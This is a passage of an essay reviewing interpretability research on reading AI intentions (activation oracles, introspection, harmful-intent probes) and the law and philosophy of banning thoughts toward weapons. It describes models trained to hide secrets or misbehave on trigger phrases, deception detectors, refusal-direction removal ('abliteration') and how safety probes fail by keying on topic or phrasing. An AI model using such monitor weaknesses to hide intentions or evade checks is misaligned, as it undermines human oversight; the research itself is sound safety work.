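*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the question-and-answer approach of *LatentQA*. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary English. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's instructions, such as whether it had been told to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict words just before or after the activations it received.

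They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to hide something, and in each case compared the oracles' results with those of the best earlier interpretability tool.

| Task | What the oracle had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21%, compared with 4% |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that the model follows without revealing it | 59%, compared with 52% |
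| User gender | The gender the model assumes a user has | Better than the earlier tools |
| Misalignment audit | What narrow training had changed, such as teaching risky financial advice | 2 out of 5, the same as an earlier tool |

These results are impressive because the oracles had never seen activations from models with secrets. In the Taboo game, an oracle could also say that the model was trying to help the user guess the word, which comes close to reading an intention. But the training labels came from instructions and texts, and an oracle trained on instructions may learn to answer "What does the model want?" by reporting the model's instructions. That answer would be wrong for a model that was only pretending to follow them.

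The question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that simply rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. For example, they compared asking why an assistant gave an answer with asking whether it did so "out of ethical concern". Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence.

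In 2026, other researchers tested the released oracles on Qwen 3 32B and found about half of the answers vague. In one experiment, they gave the model puzzles that were either complete or missing a vital fact, and took short passages from its reasoning that could appear in either case, such as "That means we only need to". The model's state should have differed between the two cases even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. However, there may have been nothing for it to find, because the model may not have noticed that anything was missing.

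A later attempt to improve the oracles suggests that the original tests were a little harsh. When asked whether a model was telling a user what they wanted to hear, an oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was only 50%. But its score for "yes" still tended to be higher when "yes" was the right answer, with an AUC of 0.83. The same researchers reduced wrong guesses in Taboo by asking each question ten times and accepting only answers that came up at least eight times. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. The method works well for random mistakes, but an oracle that consistently mistook imagining for intending would give the same wrong answer all ten times.

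### Whether a model knows what it meant to say

Researchers can also ask a model whether it intended what it said. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced their answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually said it was an accident.

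Lindsey next injected the concept "bread" into the activations before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the same concept afterwards, during the question about whether the word was an accident, didn't have a similar effect. So the model seems to check what it was representing before the forced answer, instead of just judging whether the word suits the sentence.

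This is good evidence that a model can use a record of its earlier states. But Lindsey uses "intention" to mean a representation of the output the model predicts, and the experiment varied only whether and when "bread" was active. Someone might think of "bread" and decide not to say it. A useful comparison would be to tell the model to think about bread without mentioning it, then force the word into its answer. If the model claimed it had meant to say "bread", it would be treating any earlier thought of the word as an intention.

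Self-reports are also unreliable, so a model's own account of what it intended is a poor substitute for ground truth. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named injected concepts only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated that work with open models and found that the models could notice something unusual but could not reliably identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete things.

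### Where the labels would come from

Most of these methods would improve with a large set of activations correctly labeled by attitude. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why such a set is so hard to get in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Their argument is about deceptive intentions, but much of it applies to other intentions.

One of their examples is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Someone could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. Researchers have also trained models to misbehave whenever they see a trigger phrase. The researchers' labels would accurately record the behaviour, but they wouldn't show whether the model had a plan or only a reflex. Similarly,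 if researchers tell a model to play a dishonest employee and label its lies as intentional, they have assumed an answer to whether the intention is the model's or the character's.

Training a model to have a goal doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers choose only what to reward and don't know what the model has learned from it. Even if the model has acquired the intended goal, narrow training may leave unusually obvious traces. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training of some of their test models to reduce this effect, but still describe the models as simplified and narrow. A goal that nobody planned might develop gradually, alongside many others, and apply only in some situations, so a detector that finds every deliberately trained goal could still miss it.

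Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to harder ones, as has often happened in machine learning, but argue that researchers need some clear examples of the harder cases to test this. They suggest changing a model's circumstances and beliefs and observing how its behaviour responds, which is close to what functionalists recommend. The results could also supply labels for training a probe. This method would take a lot of work and miss some intentions, but it wouldn't require trusting an instruction or the model's own account.

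### A matched test of four attitudes

The closest existing experiment seems to be in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026). A probe identified, without error, whether the sender of a message wanted the model to recognise something or to evaluate it, even though the model had to infer this from context. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right on new phrasings, so vocabulary doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. The study also found that models could represent the sender's intention without acting on it. But the probe detected the model's recognition of someone else's intention, rather than an intention of the model's own.

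A test of the model's own attitudes could use a harmless plan, such as getting a piano out of a locked theatre before morning. In one condition, the model would control a simulated removal team and have to get the piano out. In the other three, it would write a story about a theft, advise the theatre on how to prevent one, or argue that nobody could get the piano out in time. Researchers would insert the same description of the plan into all four, and the decoder would receive activations only from those words. A language model's activations depend on all the earlier text, so they could differ between conditions even though the description was the same.

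The decoder could still succeed just by detecting an earlier word such as "story". Every prompt should therefore mention a removal job, a story, a security review and a sceptical argument, and the one the model is working on should vary from prompt to prompt. The researchers should also test the decoder on plans and wording it hasn't seen, and include some models that have one role but pursue another, such as a supposed security adviser that is rewarded for getting the piano out.

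For those models, the prompt can't supply the label. Researchers could instead pause at the end of the plan, make copies, and give each copy different news:

| What the model is doing | "The piano is already out" | "The lift is broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the plan | Stops | Looks for another way and tries it |
| Writing fiction | Can carry on with the story | Can use it in the plot or ignore it |
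| Planning a defence | Asks how it got out | Records that the lift is not a risk tonight |
| Refuting the plan | Has to reconsider the argument | Uses it to support the argument |

Finally, the researchers should replace the pattern they think represents "intending" with the one for "writing fiction". The model should then stop directing the removal team but still be able to answer questions about the plan. If it could no longer answer those questions, the researchers would have removed content along with the attitude. If it still went ahead with moving the piano, the decoder might have found a pattern that the model wasn't using, as Ma and Rui's probes did in Qwen and Llama.

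The average score could hide the most important failure. If the four cases were equally common, a decoder that identified every story and every refutation but guessed at random between intending and defending would be right 75% of the time, three times the rate for guessing among all four. It would still mislabel half of the defenders as planners and half of the planners as defenders.

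## Whether detectors of harmful intent track purpose or topic

Researchers have very few models that they know intend something, but thousands of requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Many have trained probes on those requests, and some say these probes detect "harmful intent". Whether such a probe could pick out the planner depends on whose intent the labels describe and which harmless requests the researchers used for comparison.

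### What the labels describe

Researchers train these probes to separate users' harmful requests from harmless ones, so the intent is the user's. At best, a probe detects the model's estimate of what someone else wants, which the model itself may not want, as with the poisoner in the monologue. If a model formed its own plan during an innocent task, the probe's training data would contain nothing like it.

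The labels don't fully capture the user's purpose either. Suppose the planner and the defender ask a model the same question, word for word, with nothing else in the conversation. The model's activations would be identical, so no probe could tell the two users apart. A probe can detect a user's purpose only if the text contains some evidence of it. A person labelling the request would face the same limit, and would have to go by its topic or by how much damage an answer could do.

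A probe's score therefore depends heavily on the harmless examples. If every harmful request is about weapons and every harmless one is about recipes or holidays, a probe can get a perfect score just by detecting the topic of weapons. It would then flag the novelist, the defender and the sceptic as well as the planner. If the harmless examples include vaccine research, thrillers and military history, detecting the topic is no longer enough for a perfect score.

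### A direction for harmful requests

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 small language models from four families. The three models from each family were a base model, a version trained as an assistant, and an "abliterated" version, which is an assistant whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed.

For each model, Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from another called Alpaca. A request produces one activation per token, so Llorente-Saguer took the highest value of each number across the tokens, which gave a single list *x* for the whole request. The simplest direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

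*w* = (*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)) / ‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)‖

A request's score is *w·x*. On new requests, this score gave an average AUC of 0.975. Adjusting the direction to rank the training examples better raised the AUC to 0.982. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. When only 1% of harmless requests caused false alarms, the first direction caught 71% of harmful requests and the adjusted one caught 80%.

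Alpaca consists of general-purpose instructions, so Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction to the easy comparison. The tests also included 250 prompts from XSTest, which are harmless but look harmful. Average AUCs against these were between 0.975 and 0.998, so the direction doesn't simply respond to alarming words. But a typical XSTest prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, so it differs from a real threat in topic as well as purpose. Oddly, these prompts were slightly easier to separate from the harmful ones than Alpaca's were, perhaps because their phrasing helped.

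The direction depended heavily on how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. In the four assistants, Llorente-Saguer derived a second direction from the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model replies. Both directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet they were about 73° apart. Unrelated directions in spaces this large are usually much closer to 90° apart, so these two have something in common. Still, removing the second direction from the activations changed the first method's AUC by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations, not a unique feature that the model uses.

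### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The second direction is the one Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier called the refusal direction, because removing it stops a model from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found good evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the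 first position and other refused requests at the second.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another task to tell the two apart. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions were roughly 84° apart (a cosine of about 0.1).

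When a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may just make the model produce words associated with refusal. That weakens the interpretation of the refusal direction but not of the harmfulness direction, which changed the model's answer to a question about harm.

Models' harmfulness readings hardly changed even after retraining had made the models accept harmful requests. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that AUCs for abliterated models were within 0.003 of those for the assistants they came from. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can read a model's judgement separately from what the model is about to do. A monitor might therefore catch a model that recognises a request as harmful and helps anyway.

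Whether a prompt could cause harm is a question about consequences. If a defender asks for a complete model of an attack, the right answer to that question is "Certainly", because the result would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did, as we would expect if the harmfulness direction partly represented the topic.

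Their comparison is better than most because it separates what a request is like from how the model responds to it, but it doesn't hold the topic fixed. *HARC* (2026), which builds on this work, fitted both directions to 300 prompts from AdvBench and 300 from UltraChat, so the comparison was again with ordinary chat.

### Probes that learn the phrasing

Some probes track surface features of a prompt, such as its last token, rather than its topic. All of AdvBench's harmful prompts end with a full stop and almost none of Alpaca's harmless ones do, so a classifier using only final punctuation would separate the two with an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the punctuation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the instruction explained a harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 runs.

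In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes rely on such cues. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. But this is little evidence that the probes detected more than wording, because a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the same datasets.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased them without changing their meaning, accuracy on two of the datasets rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually worded. Even a probe that tracked only the topic would have separated requests about bread from requests about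 bombs.

Harmful prompts from new datasets were just as difficult to detect. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B had learned to separate harmful prompts in ForbiddenQuestions from harmless ones in Alpaca. It labelled 95% of prompts correctly in a new harmless dataset but under 1% in two new harmful ones, so it labelled almost every prompt harmless. This may be because its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were instructions, which would lead it to mistake a harmful instruction for a harmless one.

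Wang and colleagues also found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest, which seems to contradict Llorente-Saguer's results. But the two studies read activations differently and used different measures. Llorente-Saguer reported AUC, which depends only on whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. XSTest prompts could score lower than nearly all harmful requests and still exceed a threshold set using ordinary instructions.

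Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That is plausible, but they report this test only for the original datasets, where counting words is already enough to classify prompts well. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could tell someone defending against harm from someone planning it.

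In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 separate probes on Llama 3.1 8B, for categories such as weapons, data theft and employment scams. Each probe learned from 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. Average accuracy was 90% on similar prompts but 65% on new datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell this far even though the harmless prompts in the new datasets were maths problems, which are very different from harmful requests.

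Shah and colleagues also listed the words that most strongly activated some of the probes in a set of 300 text samples. The top ten for weapons at one layer included "terrorism", but also "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Nine of those ten words were also in the top ten for data theft at another layer. Many of these words would be common in news reports, so the probes may have been responding partly to a style of writing. The 55 directions were nearly the same. Shah and colleagues think this similarity shows how the model represents harmfulness, but every probe used Alpaca for its harmless examples, so the shared direction may partly reflect how the other text differs from Alpaca.

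Other recent probes also perform very differently from one dataset to the next. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports an F1 score of 99% on one dataset and 83% to 84% on two others. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches.) *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports 91% to 96% on XSTest, but 63% to 75% on ToxicChat.

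Mohammad and Bayazıt tracked how a prompt's score changes from layer to layer. Scores for harmful prompts rose steadily while those for harmless ones stayed flat or wavered, which they interpret as the model working out the user's intent in its later layers. Harmful and harmless prompts do become easier to separate in later layers, but the difference could still be one of topic. They also found nearly the same directions when they used different random parts of the training data, which shows that the directions weren't flukes but not whether they track intent or topic.

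### Changing only the harmless examples

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to build a probe that could monitor a conversation about biology or chemistry as the model wrote its replies, without being triggered by alarming words alone. Earlier probes of this kind gave most weight to the few highest-scoring words, so naming a dangerous organism could be enough to trigger them.

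Their probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens. During training, the score for the whole conversation is the average of its eight highest windows:

score = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest 16-token averages)

A second rule penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes. Neighbouring windows overlap, so eight of them can cover as few as 23 tokens, and one extreme score could still raise all eight. The method therefore reduces the influence of isolated words but does not ensure that the evidence comes from different parts of the conversation.

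He and colleagues mainly report a version of AUC that focuses on low false-alarm rates, which matter most when real planners are rare. It is roughly the average share of harmful conversations caught as the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, with each doubling of the rate weighted equally. Random guessing would score about 2%.

The new method raised the average score on two biology tests from 65% to 82% with Llama 3.1, from 61% to 80% with Qwen3, and from 71% to 85% with Gemma 2, compared with the earlier method it was based on. Ordinary AUC for Llama rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, so most of the improvement would not have been visible from AUC alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful conversations caught rose by 35.55%, which probably means percentage points. With Llama, the new probe did about as well on biology as a language model trained to classify the conversations,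 and it needed far less compute to run.

The new method scored 94% to 96% on one biology test but only 67% to 74% on the other. The first test combined 7,000 harmful conversations with 11,000 harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The second consisted of conversations about biology, some of which broke the rules. An older method that had scored 93% with Llama on the first test scored only 20% on the second. The harmful conversations also differed between the tests, so the harmless ones may not explain the whole drop.

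The chemistry tests are a cleaner comparison, because the harmful examples stayed the same and only the harmless ones changed. The new method's scores were:

| Harmless examples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Chat about other subjects | 87.6% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| Chat about chemistry | 68.0% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

The probe was much worse at separating harmful requests from harmless chat when the chat was also about chemistry, so it relied partly on topic. It can't have relied on topic alone, because 68% is still far better than guessing. The probe also almost perfectly separated harmful requests from science exam questions, many of which were about chemistry. This isn't good evidence that it detected the questions' purpose, because it could have relied on their distinctive format.

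### Crossword clues, novels and games

A text can contain a dangerous word without discussing anything dangerous. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "Plague killed thousands", from mentioning it, as in "'Plague' has six letters". To test whether probes make this distinction, He and colleagues combined 64 biological terms with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections, translations and questions about where a word comes from. They kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent.

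Every probe and the language model trained as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, so the difficulty isn't limited to probes. The new method, which requires more evidence, beat the one it was based on by only 1.5 percentage points of ordinary AUC with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen. It still had trouble telling a crossword clue from a harmful request.

Counter-speech would be a harder test. Someone condemning a threat may quote a whole paragraph of it, and a historian may quote an attacker's letters at length. A method that looks for sustained evidence could do worse on these texts than on a single alarming word, because the threatening language runs throughout the quotation. The probe would have to recognise that the writer doesn't endorse what is quoted.

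In two examples from He and colleagues, novelists wanted believable names for fictional diseases, and one suggested "Neo-Ebola". The earlier method raised false alarms, while the new one correctly labelled the requests harmless. This is encouraging, but neither novelist asked how an attack would work. A thriller writer who wanted a realistic plot would be a much better test.

Most of the probes failed when users asked for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player tries to spread a disease. These users have a goal and want a plan that works, but only within the game. To label their requests correctly, a detector would have to recognise that they have an intention and that carrying it out would harm nobody.

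Defenders remain the hardest case because their conversations with a model would probably be long, professional and full of technical terms. He et al. found that their probe still did worse on such conversations, since they can produce the same sustained pattern as planning an attack.

Even a perfectly accurate detector might flag the defender. The instructions for He and colleagues' comparison classifier allow biology for medical, historical or defensive purposes only if the conversation contains no guidance for an attack. They also count academic or hypothetical discussions as harmful if these would make a real attack possible. This rule is sensible for deciding what a model should help with, but it depends mainly on what an answer would enable. A detector that followed it perfectly would flag a defender who had modelled a complete attack and ignore someone planning an attack who asked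 only for train times.

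## What a fair ban on thinking toward weapons would have to prove

Governments that ban biological weapons have to decide whether to ban a purpose or anything that might serve it, because the same pathogen can go into a weapon or a vaccine. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), summarises Article I of the treaty, which came into force in 1975, as a promise by states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. The full article covers any agent whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs.

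### Laws about purpose and laws about content

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), which implements the convention, contains two main offences. One is knowingly developing or possessing a biological agent "for use as a weapon", which carries up to life in prison. The other, which Congress added in 2001, is knowingly possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. It carries up to ten years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned an attack. They can compare what someone has with what a vaccine project would need.

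The UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* has a similar pair of offences. Section 57 covers people who possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose, though they can defend themselves by showing that they had a different purpose. Section 58 covers people who collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, whatever they want it for, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Parliament later extended section 58 to viewing such information online and specified that reasonable excuses include journalism, academic research and having no reason to suspect what a document contained.

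If the planner, the novelist, the defender and the sceptic all downloaded the same attack manual, section 58 could apply to all four. The defender and the sceptic could probably claim academic research as a reasonable excuse. The novelist would have to persuade a court that fiction is also a reasonable excuse, which is possible because the section's list of excuses isn't exhaustive.

Lawyers also distinguish purpose from knowledge and recklessness. People act with purpose when they are trying to bring about a result, with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly when they consciously take an unjustified risk of it. Vilares and colleagues looked for the difference between knowledge and recklessness in brain scans. The planner's purpose is to cause an outbreak. A supplier who has read the plan and sells the planner equipment may want only the money, but knows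 what will probably happen. A defender who leaves a complete attack model on an unprotected server is reckless. A perfect detector of intentions would flag only the planner, although the supplier and the defender might contribute just as much to an attack.

None of these laws applies to someone who only thinks. Even the broadest requires an agent, an article, a document or some outward act. A ban that relied on a decoder would remove that requirement, so the decoder would have to supply all the evidence.

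### How prosecutors tried to separate plans from fantasies

In 2012, the wife of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, found disturbing pictures on their laptop and installed software to record how he used it. She discovered that he had been discussing with strangers how to kidnap, kill and eat women he knew, including her. She moved out with their daughter and went to the authorities, and prosecutors charged Valle with conspiracy to kidnap. The case, which reached the Second Circuit appeals court as *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015), depended on whether he intended any of this or was only imagining it.

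Valle had exchanged messages with 24 people he met on a fetish website. Eight to ten agents and about two prosecutors decided that his conversations with 21 of them were fantasy and that the other three were real conspirators. The lead agent, Corey Walsh, testified at the trial that people in the fantasy messages said they were fantasising, while those in the ones classed as real said they were serious and shared names, dates, apparent photographs of the women and details of past crimes.

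A jury convicted Valle, but the trial judge overturned the conspiracy verdict, and the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority found the same features in the "real" and "fantasy" chats, including real photographs, dates, prices, claims of surveillance and imaginary equipment. Valle agreed on a kidnapping price of $4,000 with a supposed fantasist and the same price with a supposed conspirator. One evening he discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, discussed kidnapping her in a "fantasy" one. In many of the "fantasy" chats, nobody mentioned fantasy.

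The supposedly real plans also made little sense. Valle had agreed to kidnap one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day, while luring his wife to India or Pakistan. He never learned his correspondents' real names, and there was no sign that he had tried to phone or meet them. He claimed to own a mountain house that didn't exist. He had asked a college friend for her address, but when an English correspondent with whom he was discussing her asked for it months later, Valle replied that he wasn't sure of it.

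Prosecutors also relied on what Valle did outside the chats. He had searched the internet for ways to kidnap people, and he had lunch with the college friend during the period when he and the Englishman were chatting about her. The majority replied that interest in a crime doesn't prove intent to commit it, and that Valle took his wife and baby to the lunch. Under the rule they applied, if the evidence supports guilt and innocence about equally, a reasonable jury must have a reasonable doubt.

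Judge Straub dissented, and some of his points are strong. He thought the majority had examined the evidence piece by piece when the jury was entitled to consider it together. Valle wrote a "blueprint" only for the plot with the Englishman, and told him it was an "absolute truth" that they would carry it out. After his arrest, Valle told an agent that the Englishman was more serious than the others. Straub also called the majority's reasoning circular, because they discounted the internet searches on the ground that Valle was fantasising, which was what the jury had to decide.

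The majority's comparison is a good model for testing a decoder, even if Straub was right about what the jury was entitled to conclude. The 21 other relationships worked as a control group, because they showed what Valle wrote when even the prosecutors thought he was only imagining. A decoder that found "kidnap", a name and a date in his brain would have found them in both groups. To be useful, it would have had to detect a difference between them that researchers already knew distinguished intending from imagining.

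Evidence of action was more persuasive in a related case. A jury convicted Michael Vanhise, one of Valle's three alleged conspirators, of plotting with two other men, Asch and Meltz, to kidnap members of his own family. Vanhise argued that, like Valle, he was only fantasising, but the Second Circuit upheld the verdict. According to the ruling on Asch's appeal, published by FindLaw, Asch had discussed the kidnapping with Meltz by phone, then travelled to another state to meet Vanhise and look at places to leave a body. Someone absorbed in a fantasy could conceivably do all this, but is much less likely to do it than to type messages at home.

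### Whether anyone should punish a proven intention

Suppose a decoder could prove a firm intention. Mendlow argues in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018) that punishing the intention would still be unjust, after rejecting the usual reasons for this view.

One argument against punishing thoughts is that they are harmless. Mendlow replies that someone who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity and taking it, and that people tend to stick to their decisions even when they should reconsider. Such an intention can be as dangerous as keeping explosives, which the law readily punishes. Another argument is that a mere intention wrongs nobody. But if that were true, you couldn't resent someone for intending to kill you, or demand that they give up the idea.

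The remaining reason, that nobody can prove an intention until someone acts on it, doesn't always hold, because what people say can be better evidence of intention than what they do. In an example Mendlow takes from the lawyer Glanville Williams, a man fills his pipe beside a haystack and lights a match. Watching him won't settle whether he wants to smoke or to burn the haystack, but a believable confession would. Valle's case shows the limits of this argument, because he wrote thousands of messages and the difficulty was deciding which of them, if any, to believe.

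Mendlow's own argument has two premises:

1. The state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it could, in principle, use force to stop that wrongdoing simply because it is wrong.
2. The state may not forcibly change people's thoughts simply because the thoughts are wrong.

Mendlow argues that the state may not punish thoughts. His first premise, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish only what it may also stop by force. For example, the police may seize stolen goods from a fleeing thief, and a court may also punish the theft. His second premise is that the state may not forcibly remove a thought, because people have a right of mental integrity. To test this premise, he imagines a device that reliably detects evil intentions and removes them without doing any other damage. He thinks it would be wrong to use the device merely because an intention was wicked.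 If he is right, a more accurate decoder wouldn't make punishing thoughts any fairer.

Mendlow allows exceptions to this right when public safety requires the state to interfere with a mind. The police may use a stun grenade on a terrorist about to detonate a bomb, even though it disrupts the terrorist's intention. He would even allow the state to detain people for their thoughts alone if nothing less intrusive would protect the public, though he doubts that any state could show this. So the state might be allowed to stop the planner even if it may not punish them.

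The philosopher Douglas Husak takes the opposing view. He asks why someone shouldn't deserve punishment if overwhelming evidence shows that they firmly intend a crime but haven't acted. Mendlow finds no good answer in the traditional reasons, so his own premises matter a great deal. They are open to challenge, and he doesn't claim to justify them fully. In *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), Brennan-Marquez agrees that the powers to punish and to control are connected, but thinks the connection runs the other way.

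In *Think Again*, Wallace-Wolf (2021) defends the same immunity on different grounds. Wallace-Wolf argues that thinking partly consists of believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when it isn't, so anyone who has an interest in being able to think also has an interest in being free to form intentions, including odious ones. This explains why the planner's intention might deserve protection that the planner's equipment does not.

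Mendlow's device already exists in a crude form for artificial minds, since researchers can remove a concept from a model's activations or steer the model towards a different decision. If such a mind had a right of mental integrity, his argument would forbid both editing its intentions and punishing it for them, except where safety required the editing. If it had no such right, developers could edit it freely, but that wouldn't show that anyone may punish it, because the Enforceability Constraint makes the power to stop something a necessary but not sufficient condition for the power to punish it.

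### What Bostrom and Shulman propose for digital minds

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech. One reason it gives is that an AI might create conscious beings inside its mind and abuse them, so regulators might have to monitor its private thoughts. In that case, the thinking itself would harm the victims. Planning an attack on a city harms no one there until someone acts, so this reason doesn't justify a ban on planning.

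Bostrom and Shulman also think AIs with criminal intentions might need close surveillance while other defences are still weak. They propose a digital inspector with full access to a private computer, which would report whether there was criminal activity and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it works.

This is a clever way to protect privacy, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. If the inspector mistook the defender for a planner and then forgot what it had read, it would destroy the evidence that could clear the defender. The inspector would have to keep a sealed record of every case it reported, so that someone could appeal.

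They add that society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs that it restricts for public safety, and that keeping copies of early systems would let society compensate them later. The same could apply to a system that an inspector wrongly stopped. These suggestions are tentative. In a reply under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, one of the two described the list as a working outline of a book they had abandoned.

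### Three possible bans

A legislature could ban the intention to make a weapon, ban detailed plans for weapons whatever anyone wants them for, or ban only steps toward making or using one. If detectors were perfect, the three bans would treat the four minds as follows:

| | Planner | Novelist | Defender | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the intention | Guilty once the intention forms | Free | Free | Free |
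| Ban the plan, with licences | Guilty once the plan is detailed enough | Guilty if the plot would really work | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Ban steps toward action | Free until the first step | Free | Free, but may need a licence for materials | Free |

The best argument for banning the intention is that only the planner has it. The defender could work out every detail of an attack without fear of arrest, and the authorities could act before anyone was in danger. Acting early would be especially valuable with a digital mind, which might need only seconds to go from decision to attack.

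But enforcing this ban would require more than any decoder has so far shown. Enforcers would have to prove that the intention belonged to the system rather than to a character in a story, that it was a decision rather than an inclination, that it was to carry out a real release, and that it would guide the system's actions. They would also have to distinguish that intention from the same system's fantasies, as Valle's prosecutors failed to do in his case.

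Each of these could be wrong about an innocent mind, such as a system that voices a poisoner in a novel. If Mendlow is right, the ban would also be unjust to the real planners it punished. It would miss the supplier, the careless defender and any system that would give a plan to anyone who asked without caring what happened next. It could also miss a group of copies that divided an attack into small tasks, if none of them knew what the tasks were for.

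Banning the plan avoids most of these difficulties. A complete plan is dangerous whoever has it, because it can leak or be stolen, and a careful defender's plan would be particularly useful to a thief. Decoders are also better at reading content than attitudes. A sensible ban would cover only plans complete enough to use, not words such as "pathogen", and defenders would get licences in advance. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly possesses certain dangerous pathogens without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years, even if they meant no harm.

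A licence works less well for thoughts than for pathogens, because people can usually avoid acquiring a pathogen but can't always tell where a line of reasoning will lead. An unlicensed sceptic may have to work out most of an attack to learn why it would fail, and would commit a crime by discovering that the attack would work. Section 58 excuses people who didn't know what a document contained, but that excuse would protect sceptics only until they understood what they had worked out. The ban would also wrong the careful novelist. It would miss planners with a licence, who would be the most dangerous, and planners who firmly intended an attack but hadn't worked out the details.

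An advantage of banning only steps toward action is that other people can check the evidence. Such a ban also fits Mendlow's argument, because the state may use force to stop an action. The state could intervene before a release. Steps could include ordering restricted materials, recruiting helpers or sending a usable plan to someone else, and Asch's journey would count.

Steps can be ambiguous too, as the man by the haystack shows. A defender and a planner might order the same material, so a court would still need evidence of purpose. A decoder might one day provide some of it. The ban would wrong fewer people than the others, mainly defenders who kept poor records of what they were doing. But it could miss a planner whose first visible step was also the last. For digital minds, the best remedy is probably to require permission before the most dangerous actions, so that a fast system couldn't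 take that step alone.

### Ten planners in a million minds

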